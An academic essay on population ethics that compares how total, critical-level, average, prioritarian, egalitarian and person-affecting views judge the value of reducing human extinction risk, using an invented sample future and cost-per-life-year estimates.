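# Whether Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction Is Good on Different Moral Views

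## What is being compared when we ask whether survival is good

Human extinction is the end of humanity with no successors that we would count as continuing it. Most people assume that making it less likely is good, partly because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people. But those people will all die eventually anyway, many of them painfully and too young. Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that extinction is different because nobody outlives them. Whether preventing extinction does good beyond sparing the people alive at the time therefore depends on whether it is good for others to come after them.

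Survival is open to doubt as a good because the future would contain misery as well as happiness. *Pessimism about the Future* opens with a hypothetical asteroid collision that would destroy all sentient life on Earth and release gases that keep such life from evolving again. The collision would be bad for some of its victims, who had more good ahead of them, and good for others, who had mostly suffering ahead. It would also prevent a great many births, some leading to good lives and others to bad ones. In the paper's terms, an optimist judges the collision very bad overall, a pessimist judges it good, and an agnostic thinks the comparison is too unclear to judge.

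Few philosophers cared more about human survival than Derek Parfit, but he was hesitant about whether history had been good. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) asked whether the past had been "worth it", meaning whether its happiness had outweighed its suffering. Judging from the parts he knew about, he was weakly inclined to think so. Knutsson (2016), who discusses whether an empty world could be better than a populated one, points out that Parfit allowed this might be wishful thinking. About the future, Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make it very good, which Mogensen remarks falls well short of saying that they will. In the third volume, Parfit (2017) added that some of our successors might live lives that gave everyone, even those who had suffered most, reasons to be glad that the Universe exists, though he did not think such lives would justify the suffering.

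In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, Kahane distinguishes two meanings of "worth it". It can mean that the good outweighs the bad, or that the good could not have come about without the bad. A history with a positive balance might still not have been worth it if people could have had equally great goods without the horrors. Whether the past was worth it in either sense does not determine what we should do now. If the past was so terrible that no future could make up for it, it would have been better if humans had never existed. But, as Parfit saw, nobody can act on that, and a good future would still be worth having.

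He went on to make a less secure suggestion, in a passage that Knutsson quotes. It may be enough to ask whether the future *might* be worth it, or even just whether the near future will be, and to leave the rest to our descendants. Even if our children's lives were going to be worse than nothing, he argued, they might choose to bear that burden for the sake of a good future later on. Knutsson replies that a child who dies in agony before forming any opinion has not chosen to bear anything. He also thinks the argument overlooks that the longer humanity lasts, the more chances there are for someone to bring about a future far worse than an empty one. The second reply seems decisive against relying on what might be worth it, because the chance of great good has to be weighed against the chance of great harm.

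### The terms

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, as distinct from which acts are right. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five can agree that one death is a better outcome than five. Similarly, even if an empty future would be better, it does not follow that anyone may bring it about. Knutsson thinks an empty future would be better than the one we can expect, but rejects violence outright and recommends working to make the future less bad.

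Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. On a numerical scale of welfare, zero separates lives that are worth living from lives that are not, though philosophers disagree about how to define that level. A life can contain terrible suffering and still be above zero.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a future has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 and a nine-in-ten chance of being worth −20, its expected value is 10 − 18 = −8. Although this future might be very good, its expected value is lower than that of no future, which is 0.

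An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives examples of the second kind, including a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Greaves also notes that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is premature extinction. People who doubt that extinction would be bad may well regard the permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, so an argument against reducing extinction risk is not automatically an argument against reducing existential risk in general.

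### Making the question exact

"Would it be better if humanity survived?" is still too vague to answer. Mogensen makes it more precise by comparing possible histories of the world that share our actual past but differ in whether humans die out by some date *t*. In the survival case, we assume only that humanity lasts until *t*, then consider how long we should expect it to last after that and how well we should expect things to go. So *t* can be quite soon, such as the end of this century, without limiting the question to this century. An early date makes sense because we have more control over survival in the near term, and because new weapons and technologies may make the present unusually dangerous.

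An early date also makes it easier to decide who counts as human, which is a harder problem. The far future might contain no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still much like ours in character. Mogensen doubts that most of us would see this as equivalent to extinction, and argues that who we count as human should depend on why we care about survival. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists will look for likeness to present people, while someone who cares about which values govern the future can accept very alien descendants, provided that they became alien for good reasons.

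In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes cases where members of our species live on but humanity arguably does not. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it has ended in all three cases and would also end if computer minds replaced us. This definition may capture what many people hope will last, but it is awkward for asking whether survival is good. That question is interesting only if humanity can survive in a wretched state. If a wretched future does not count as survival, then survival is good largely by definition.

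When we ask whether human survival is good, we count every being that matters morally, including animals, in the value of either future. Other sentient life could survive human extinction; in Mogensen's example, an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to wipe out species only distantly related to ours.

How bad extinction is depends on what we compare it with. Suppose an engineered virus is going to kill everyone in 2060. The most similar outcome in which humanity survives 2060 may be one where the same virus works a little more slowly and kills everyone in 2061. Compared with that outcome, extinction in 2060 is hardly a loss.

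The same puzzle arises when philosophers try to say why death is bad for the person who dies. Suppose a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. If the crash had still happened but she had not died that day, perhaps she would have lain in hospital with dreadful injuries and died a few weeks later. By that comparison her death was no great misfortune, which is absurd. Jeff McMahan proposes imagining instead that the crash never happened, while changing as little as possible of her life up to then, and comparing her death with the decades she would otherwise have had. Mogensen treats extinction in the same way, removing its cause as completely as possible and keeping the rest of history as it is. Extinction caused by the virus is therefore compared with a history in which there is no virus.

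This removes much of the difference between extinction and other existential catastrophes, since a humanity that the virus never touched is not struggling to recover from it. The method is harder to apply when the cause is already part of our history. A person who dies of an illness that spoiled her last twenty years has no obvious healthy past to hold fixed. Climate change raises the same problem. Existing and planned fossil-fuel infrastructure already puts the target of limiting warming to 1.5 °C out of reach, so imagining a future without warming would mean changing too much of the past, and it is hard to say how much warming we should leave in.

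### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that humanity dies out by *t*. Let *S* be the expected value of the future if humanity survives past *t*, and *X* its expected value if humanity does not. As things stand, our prospects are worth

*p* × *X* + (1 − *p*) × *S*.

An effort that lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p* moves that much probability from *X* to *S*, and so adds Δ*p* × (*S* − *X*). Most efforts do other things as well. Work against pandemics also prevents outbreaks that would have killed millions without ending humanity, and a treaty that prevents a war may change what sort of society survives. If *K* stands for the value of all such side effects, then

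value of the effort = Δ*p* × (*S* − *X*) + *K*.

An effort that only delays extinction, or turns a fatal disaster into a nearly fatal one, leads to an outcome worse than *S*, and we have to include the shortfall in *K*.

The difference in the brackets is close to what Greaves means by the value of the future of humanity, which is the amount of value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because it is a difference, we need not decide what a world of zero value would be like, and anything that is the same in both outcomes cancels, such as the pleasures of distant aliens whom we never meet. The past also cancels if the value of a history is the sum of the welfare in it, but not if value depends on average welfare across all the lives ever lived, because how future people change that average depends on how well past people fared.

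Moral views differ on how to calculate *S* and *X*. Adding up welfare, averaging it, counting only effects on particular people, giving priority to the relief of suffering, and valuing things besides welfare can each give different numbers for the same two futures. Farmed and wild animals matter to both terms, because people affect animals for as long as we exist, and some animals would outlast us. *S* also depends on what surviving agents would want, on the chance that they would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far (an s-risk), and on option value, the value of leaving a decision to people who may later be able to make it better. *X* depends on what would follow us, whether another civilisation or nothing, and *K* depends on how extinction is averted. Caution about bad outcomes and doubts about exact probabilities instead give reasons not to multiply and add in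 this way at all. If we are unsure which moral view is right, the formula gives several answers, and we have to find a way to combine them.

In the formula, when side effects are small, an effort is good if *S* is greater than *X* and bad if *S* is less than *X*. The size of Δ*p* affects only how good or bad the effort is.

A person who defends work on extinction risk may be making any of three claims. The first is that the work's value has a positive sign, meaning that the formula gives a number above zero on one's best estimates. The second is that the sign is robust, meaning that the number stays above zero when one replaces those estimates, or the moral view behind them, with others that a reasonable person could hold. The third is that the work deserves priority, meaning that it does more good than other uses of the same money and effort.

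Someone can be quite sure that reducing extinction risk is good and still deny that it should be the top priority. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that money invested at a real return of 5% grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who want to help the far future need a special reason to spend it now. An unusually dangerous present might be such a reason, but not if the danger never passes. If extinction risk stayed at, say, 10% a century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, so surviving this one would secure much less than if the risk later fell. Alexandrie and Maya Eden have used population models to examine whether the loss of all future generations makes extinction risk the top priority.

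Two essays frame the current debate about whether reducing extinction risk is good or bad. In 2018 Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, concluded that efforts to reduce the risk look good in expectation on most views that judge acts by their consequences, with verdicts running from neutral to extremely positive. Their essay takes up *S*, *X* and *K* in turn. By *S* they mainly mean a future in which our descendants settle space, because such futures account for nearly all the people and other beings we should expect to exist. DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the value is not robustly positive, partly because reasonable people can hold that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. Both could be right, since a best estimate can be positive without being robust. They disagree directly about priority. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would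 give the work a prominent place among efforts to improve the long-term future, while DiGiovanni thinks that reducing s-risks and improving the course of the future are more promising.

### A sample future

Applying different moral views to the same case makes it easier to see where they differ. The population below is invented and is not a forecast.

| Group | Number of people | Welfare of each | If humanity survives | If humanity goes extinct |
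|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past and present people | 120 billion | +5 on average | Exist | Exist |
| Future people with good lives | 980 billion | +10 | Exist | Never exist |
| Future people with terrible lives | 20 billion | −30 | Exist | Never exist |

If humanity survives, 1,000 billion more people will exist than if it goes extinct. Past and present people average +5 in either case, which assumes that extinction doesn't harm the people alive when it happens. In reality it could harm them greatly, and on almost any view that harm is a reason to prevent extinction, but leaving it out isolates the value of future people existing.

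The future in the table is better than the past for 49 people in every 50 and much worse for the other one. Each good life is twice as far above zero welfare as the average life so far. Each terrible life is three times as far below zero as a good life is above it, and there are more than twice as many terrible lives as there are people alive today. An optimist and a pessimist could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether this future should happen. For simplicity, the case leaves out uncertainty about what survival would bring, animals, anything of value besides welfare, and any other civilisation that could take our place.

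## Views that add up or average everyone's welfare

On the simplest views, the value of a population depends only on how many people ever live, *N*, and their average welfare, *A*. If humanity goes extinct in the sample future, *N* is 120 billion and *A* is 5. If humanity survives, *N* is 1,120 billion. The good lives add 9,800 billion units of welfare and the terrible lives take away 600 billion, so *A* is 8.75. Four well-known views combine these numbers differently.

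| View | Value of an outcome | Extinction | Survival | Difference | Survival is worse if terrible lives exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *N* × *A* | 600 billion | 9,800 billion | +9,200 billion | 25% of future lives |
| Critical level of 5 | *N* × (*A* − 5) | 0 | 4,200 billion | +4,200 billion | 12.5% |
| Variable value | *g*(*N*) × *A* | 375 billion | 1,485 billion | +1,110 billion | 20% |
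| Average | *A* | 5 | 8.75 | +3.75 | 12.5% |

In the last column, the number of future people stays at 1,000 billion and the number with terrible lives varies. Survival is good on all four views in the original case, but the views differ on how many terrible lives it would take to make survival bad. The differences in the fifth column are not all in the same unit, so only their signs are directly comparable.

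### The total view and its stakes

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Each additional good life adds its full welfare to that sum, no matter how many people have already lived, so the value of survival grows in proportion to the number of future people.

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, or 70 trillion future lives in all. Everyone now alive gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Together they give up as much welfare as 7 million whole lives contain, and they save 700 million future lives in expectation. If those lives are as good as ours, the net gain is 99 times the sacrifice. Greaves and Ord consider a million years very conservative, because even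 a small chance of lasting until the Sun dries out the Earth would make humanity's expected future much longer.

Other estimates are much higher. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Nick Bostrom's calculation that a civilisation spread between the stars and running minds on computers could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should care much more about ensuring that such a future happens than about making it happen sooner. Delay shrinks that future only slowly, as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about two parts in ten billion of the reachable universe. At that rate, humanity would lose 1% of it in 50 million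 years, which roughly equals the expected gain from lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

If the average future life were at −1 instead of +1, the same multiplication would make preventing extinction astronomically bad. Someone who accepts the total view but does not know whether future welfare will be positive on balance can therefore conclude that survival matters enormously, because of the number of lives involved, but not whether it is good or bad. The sample future also sets terrible lives at −30, a figure that people who give more weight to suffering will dispute.

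Even if the future is good, preventing extinction need not take priority over preventing smaller disasters. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only extinction rules out all later generations. Alexandrie and Eden grant the total view and an enormous, good future, but they point out that Parfit's comparison assumes the population recovers after the lesser war. For each disaster, they divide the share of all present and future lives that would be lost by the share of the current population that would be killed. For extinction, this ratio is 1. If governments already spend their money wherever it saves the most current lives, an extra dollar does the most long-run good when spent on preventing the disaster with the highest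 ratio.

Whether population recovers depends on why people have children. If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is again 1. If natural resources limit population, as Malthus thought, each survivor has more land and the population recovers. But then permanently increasing the supply of resources also enlarges every later generation, so saving lives is no longer the obvious way to increase long-run population. In Robert Barro and Gary Becker's economic model, a disaster makes labour scarce and raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children, which may reduce births. In this model, with the numbers Alexandrie and Eden use, the proportional loss grows over time for disasters that kill more than about 13% of people, and the ratio peaks at just under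 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35%. They take this to show only that such cases are possible.

Their strongest example does not depend on those numbers. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, earns the same and has as many children, so the population stays at half of what it would have been. They also calculate that a package of bed nets and investment, costing about $45,000 per life saved, would be about 1,000 times as cost-effective as a published estimate for biosecurity. They rightly warn against taking this figure literally, since multiplying by 10²⁴ expected future lives makes any permanent proportional change in population look enormous. Their argument counts against giving extinction prevention unique priority, but not against the claim that it is good.

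### The repugnant conclusion

The main objection to the total view is that it implies that, for any population of people with very good lives, there is a better, larger population in which every life is barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at +100 have a total of 1,000 billion units of welfare, and 1,100 billion people at +1 have 1,100 billion, so the second population is better on this view. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion. He pictured people who never suffer but have nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

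Most people in the sample future live well, at +10, so one can welcome that future without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view also does not imply that we should have as many children as possible. The online introduction *Population Ethics* points out that how best to promote total welfare is an empirical matter, and that a larger population may have worse lives. The Repugnant Conclusion becomes a relevant objection when the case for survival rests on huge numbers of drab lives, or when survival replaces one kind of population with another. Mogensen gives the example of a human civilisation that displaces a far larger number of wild animals whose lives are barely worth living.

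One reply, defended by John Broome and Michael Huemer, is that nobody can adequately grasp numbers this large, so we should not trust our intuitions about them. In *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022), Mogensen finds the arguments for this unconvincing. A better reply is that the alternatives are at least as hard to accept. Greaves and Ord explain that, according to a series of impossibility theorems, any view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has some other unwelcome feature. For instance, it may rank outcomes in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, or it may make it better to add miserable people than happy ones. Budolfson and Spears start from the same result in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022). The theorems show that at least one plausible principle is false, but not which one, so they make the Repugnant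 Conclusion easier to accept but do not prove it.

Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have pointed out a way to avoid the conclusion while still adding up welfare. Suppose a life's welfare is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures higher goods, such as autonomy and understanding, and *b* measures lower ones, such as simple pleasures. We add the pairs number by number and rank the totals by *a*, using *b* only to break ties. One life at (100, 0) is then better than any number of lives at (0, 1). Mogensen calls this lexical total utilitarianism and notes that it also allows one life with some higher good to outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly bad. On the simple version, such a life can even outweigh any number of lives of extreme pain if all of that pain counts as a lower bad, so the view is plausible only if agony reduces *a*. To apply it to the sample future, we would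 therefore have to know whether a life at −30 has a negative *a* or only a negative *b*.

### Raising the bar for new lives

Critical-level views, defended by Broome and by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by holding that a new life makes an outcome better only if its welfare is above some critical level *c*. The value of an outcome is *N* × (*A* − *c*), where *N* is the number of people and *A* is their average welfare. If *c* is zero, this is the total view. If *c* is positive, adding people whose lives are barely worth living makes the outcome worse.

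In the sample future, survival adds 9,200 − 1,000*c* billion units of value, where *c* is the critical level. If the critical level is 5, survival adds 4,200 billion. At 9.2 the sum is zero, and at any higher level survival is bad. At 9.5, each good life adds only half a unit and each terrible life takes away 39.5, so the 49 good lives in every 50 add 24.5 units, which is less than the one terrible life takes away.

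Another reason to adopt a positive critical level, besides avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, is that it makes one long life worth more than several short ones with the same total welfare. With a level of 5, a life at 10 adds 5 to the value of the outcome, while two lives at 5 add nothing. This has odd results for some imagined futures. Robin Hanson has predicted an economy of minds copied from human brains, in which copies lasting minutes or hours do most of the work. On the total view, each of these copies adds a little value if its existence is pleasant. With any sizeable critical level, each counts as a loss, and Mogensen observes that Hanson's future then looks like a moral catastrophe.

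A good level is hard to choose. If it is low, the view implies something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, because a large enough population of lives just above the level is better than any population of excellent lives. If it is high, the view implies that adding ordinary good lives makes the world worse. For example, a level of 9.5 implies that the average life so far, at +5, has made the world worse.

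A positive critical level can also make it better to add miserable people than happy ones. With a level of 5, adding 100 billion people at +4 lowers the total by 100 billion, while adding one billion people at −10 lowers it by only 15 billion. Philosophers call such a result the Sadistic Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas regard the version that critical-level views face as arguably worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who rejected the total view for its treatment of mediocre lives seems to have little reason to prefer a critical-level view.

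Like the total view, critical-level views put no limit on the stakes. Someone unsure of the critical level can average the plausible levels, weighted by how likely each is. Greaves and Ord think it is reasonable to suppose that future people will have welfare above this average. If so, critical-level views taken together favour survival. But if future lives are mediocre, or if a very high level seems likely, they could favour extinction instead.

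### Averages and their background

On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, and population size does not matter in itself. Survival can still matter, because the average includes everyone who ever lives. Greaves and Ord note that living standards have risen over the centuries. Even if they stopped rising now, further generations at today's level would keep raising the average. In the sample future, the new lives average 9.2, compared with 5 for past lives, so survival raises the overall average to 8.75.

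The average view does limit how much survival can matter. However many people live at an average of 9.2, they cannot raise the overall average above 9.2, so the gain is always less than 4.2. Tarsney and Thomas give the example of ten billion people with a welfare of 1. On the average view, raising them all to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5.

Variable value views, introduced by Thomas Hurka and also discussed by Yew-Kwang Ng, are a compromise. They multiply average welfare by *g*(*N*), a function that rises with population but more and more slowly, approaching a ceiling. The table uses *g*(*N*) = 200*N* / (*N* + 200), with *N* in billions, which is an invented example with a ceiling of 200 billion. In small populations a view of this kind behaves much like the total view, and in large ones like the average view. If the sample future had ten times as many people in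 the same proportions, the value of survival would rise from 9,200 to 92,000 billion on the total view, but only from 1,110 to about 1,420 billion on this one. No future with lives of this quality could be worth more than 1,465 billion. (Hurka's second version also lets improvements in the average count for less as the average rises.)

The average view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding one billion people at −10 to the past population lowers the average from 5 to 4.88, while adding 100 billion at +4 lowers it further, to 4.55. Greaves raises another problem in the slides *Extinction risk and population ethics* (2016). If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to create someone today depends partly on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were.

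The dependence on the past turns out to affect how important survival is. If we add *m* people with average welfare *w* to a background population of *Z* people with average welfare *c*, the overall average rises by

*m* × (*w* − *c*) / (*Z* + *m*).

In the sample future this is 1,000 × 4.2 / 1,120 = 3.75. The numerator, 4,200 billion, equals the value of survival with a critical level of 5. When *Z* is much larger than *m*, the denominator hardly changes, so the gain is nearly proportional to the number of new people. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough background population, average and variable value views agree with a critical-level view whose level is the background average.

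They argue that the real background population is very large because it includes animals. Using deliberately low assumptions, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If these animals' average welfare was near zero, the average view would treat new people almost exactly as the total view does. A future ten times as large would be about ten times as important, and the cap on the stakes would only begin to matter at far larger populations. Adopting the average view may therefore not avoid the argument from astronomical numbers.

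One way to shrink the background population is to give simple animals less weight. Counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a person, as Shelly Kagan suggests, still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ people. Weighting mammals by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves about 10¹³, which is still about nine times the whole population of the sample future.

The other option is for each of us to average only over lives that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that people who do this can work against each other. Suppose Ann can create either one person at welfare 0, who will be gone when Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will still be there. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben creates the one at 6, and Ann's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5, because his average is then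 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann's average is also 3.5, so she creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5.

If the background average is below zero, which many fear is true of wild animals, the average view can favour adding lives that are not worth living. Parfit imagined a world where almost everyone is in torment and any children they had would suffer slightly less. The average view implies that they should have the children, which most philosophers find absurd. But when Mogensen and his colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding people with bad lives if this raised the average. Asked in the abstract, they leaned slightly the other way, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral. Mogensen therefore thinks that, for anyone with some sympathy for averaging,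 it need not be absurd to judge survival desirable even if it leads to lives that are on average not worth living. It is equally possible that the numbers distracted people from what the lives would be like.

### Priority to the worse off and equality

On all of these views, one more unit of welfare counts the same whether it goes to someone in misery or to someone who is already very well off. Prioritarians instead add up a function of each person's welfare, *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + …, where *f* rises more slowly the better off the person is. A gain therefore counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. It also follows that a life at −10 is worse than a life at +10 is good.

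Suppose *f* turns +10 into 7 and −30 into −60. The good lives in the sample future are then worth 6,860 billion and the terrible lives −1,200 billion, for a total of +5,660 billion, so survival is still good. But it would become bad if more than about 10% of future lives were terrible, compared with 25% on the total view. With the sample future's mix of lives, survival would be bad only if a life at −30 counted for more than 49 times as much as a life at +10. Prioritarianism therefore makes the future look worse in general, but doesn't necessarily make survival bad.

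On the standard egalitarian view, it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. This view supports an argument for extinction, because if people continue to be born, some will inevitably be worse off than others, and there will be more inequality. As far as equality is concerned, it would be best if nobody else were born.

Whether a larger population has worse inequality depends largely on how we measure it. Gustaf Arrhenius compares two people, one at 10 and one at 20, with a thousand people, one at 10 and the rest at 20. If we add up the differences between every pair of people, inequality rises from 10 to 9,990. The Gini coefficient, which divides this sum by average welfare and by the square of the population, falls from about 0.17 to 0.0005. Arrhenius also suggests counting equal relationships as good, as well as unequal ones as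 bad. The larger population has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones, so it can be the better of the two on this approach. Parfit proposed instead that inequality does not make things worse when it comes only from adding someone whose life is worth living.

The argument for extinction therefore needs an additive measure and the assumption that equality is only the absence of something bad. Mogensen finds both credible, at least if it is credible that inequality is bad in itself. But the additive measure seems doubtful when we weigh inequality against welfare. Suppose everyone so far has had a welfare of +5. Making the sample future ten times as large would multiply the welfare it adds by ten, but would multiply the sum of pairwise differences by almost sixty. With any fixed weight on inequality, a large enough future of this kind would be bad, however small the differences between people.

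An egalitarian can avoid this by letting the penalty for inequality grow only in proportion to the population. In one theory that Tarsney and Thomas describe, we calculate the penalty by multiplying the average difference in welfare between two people by the population and by a weight of less than one half, then subtract it from total welfare. (With a higher weight, making someone better off could make the outcome worse.) Survival in the sample future creates an average difference of about 2.3, so the penalty is less than 1,300 billion, compared with a welfare gain of 9,200 billion. On this theory, equality counts in favour of extinction, but the welfare gain from survival far outweighs it.

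Most egalitarians allow that welfare can outweigh equality, so even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that extinction would be better in one respect. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen argued for staying committed to humanity's survival while taking the arguments against it seriously.

A similar argument from justice could be harder to outweigh. If making the world more just means preventing injustices, and people will always commit some, then it would also be best for justice if no more people were born. Political philosophers often give justice more weight than egalitarians give equality. John Rawls, for example, held that an injustice is tolerable only when it is needed to avoid a greater one. But Mogensen notes that philosophers have written almost nothing about how to add up justice and injustice across a whole world. Without such an account, we cannot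 tell whether a long and mostly just future would be worse in terms of justice than a future with no people.

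## Views that count only effects on particular people

Views that add up or average welfare give weight to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Many people doubt that we should give them weight. Jan Narveson expressed this doubt in a 1973 slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy ..." Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces the slogan's appeal to the ideas that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If both ideas are right, creating a happy person does not in itself make anything better.

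Philosophers call views that count only effects on particular people "person-affecting". These views count the harm that extinction does to people alive at the time. But they leave out most or all of the value that later generations have on the total view, and on some versions the existence of those generations may even count against survival.

### Present people and necessary people

Presentism counts only the welfare of people alive when we choose. Necessitarianism counts only the welfare of people who will exist whatever we choose. If *w*ᵢ(*x*) is the welfare of person *i* in outcome *x*, the value of *x* on either view is

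*V*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*).

Presentists include only people now alive in this sum, and necessitarians include only people who exist in every outcome open to us. Thornley calls the people left out of the sum "extra".

In the sample future, survival and extinction are equally good on both views, because the 1,000 billion future people are extra and extinction harms nobody already alive. Suppose instead that a catastrophe kills eight billion people who would have lived for another 40 years on average.

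| View | Catastrophe tomorrow | Catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 320 billion life-years lost | Almost nothing lost |
| Necessitarianism, if our choice does not affect who is born | 320 billion life-years lost | 320 billion life-years lost |
| Necessitarianism, if our choice changes who is born | 320 billion life-years lost | Almost nothing lost |

Presentists today have almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe in the distant future, since nearly everyone now alive will be dead by then. This is a problem for their view, because every generation would do better if earlier ones had taken precautions for it. Necessitarians seem to have a better answer. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. Its victims do not exist yet, but if they will exist whether or not someone plants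 the bomb, necessitarians count their deaths in full.

*Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that almost anything we do soon changes the genetic makeup and identities of later children. Most of the people saved by a programme to prevent a catastrophe in 100 years would therefore never have existed without it. Necessitarianism, like presentism, ignores these people. The philosopher Michael Plant has used a view of this kind to argue for concentrating on short-run benefits to long-lived creatures that already exist, including humans and dogs but not chickens.

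"Wide" person-affecting views avoid this by treating different people as counterparts, whereas "narrow" views compare each person only with himself or herself. If eight billion people die early in one outcome and eight billion others live full lives in the alternative, a wide view pairs them up and counts the difference. But if humanity goes extinct, the generations that would have come after the catastrophe have no counterparts, so even a wide view does not count their happiness.

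The views described so far also ignore the misery of extra people. Thornley imagines someone who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If extra people do not count at all, this person acts wrongly, which is hard to accept. Many philosophers therefore prefer the procreation asymmetry, according to which adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy one does not make it better.

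### What averting extinction is worth to people now alive

Lewis made an early estimate of the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, counting only the people who would die. In 2018 there were 7.6 billion people, and Lewis took their mean age to be 38 and their life expectancy to be 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose about 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in all. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is 0.01% each year. A project costing a billion dollars a year would cut this yearly risk by a hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

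Multiplying these figures gives 247,000 life-years saved for a billion dollars, or about $4,000 each. Lewis's own model, which used ranges for the uncertain inputs, gave a cost per life-year of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is higher than $4,000 probably because cases where the money achieves little raise the average.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk compares well with additional healthcare spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes. Thornley supposes that $4,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child who lives another 70 years, or about $64 per year of life.

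More recent figures make the work look somewhat better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that people have about 40 years left to live on average, using a life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. The table below repeats the simple calculation with eight billion people and several levels of risk. The higher levels come from comments on Lewis's essay, where one reader thought a 5% risk by 2100 more likely and another considered a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years.

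| Inputs | Life-years at stake | Risk per year | Life-years saved by $1 billion | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 2018 | 247 billion | 0.01% | 247,000 | $4,050 |
| Newer population and age figures | 320 billion | 0.01% | 320,000 | $3,125 |
| The same, with 5% risk over a century | 320 billion | 0.05% | 1.6 million | $625 |
| The same, with 10% risk over 50 years | 320 billion | 0.2% | 6.4 million | $156 |

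The number of people and their ages make little difference. The level of risk and how much of it a given sum can remove matter much more. In the last row, a billion dollars has to be spent *every year* to keep the risk a hundredth lower. The reader who considered a one-in-ten risk assumed instead that spending a billion dollars once would lower the whole 50-year risk by a hundredth. That makes reducing the risk 50 times cheaper, at about $3 per life-year or $125 per life, and much better value than malaria nets. People with the same person-affecting view can therefore disagree about whether extinction prevention is an excellent use of money just because they disagree about the facts.

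The calculation leaves out people whom the same work would save from smaller disasters. One reader thought including them could increase the work's value tenfold. But Lewis points out that presentists should value the work less if the risk is low now and will rise later. A billion dollars spent ten years from now protects fewer of the people they count, because some will have died and presentists don't count those born in the meantime.

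Extending the lives of existing people can also conflict with preventing extinction. Bostrom considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which could kill everyone but could also cure diseases and reverse ageing. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If everyone's risk stayed at that level, people could expect to live for about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if

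(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, *x* would have to be below 33%.

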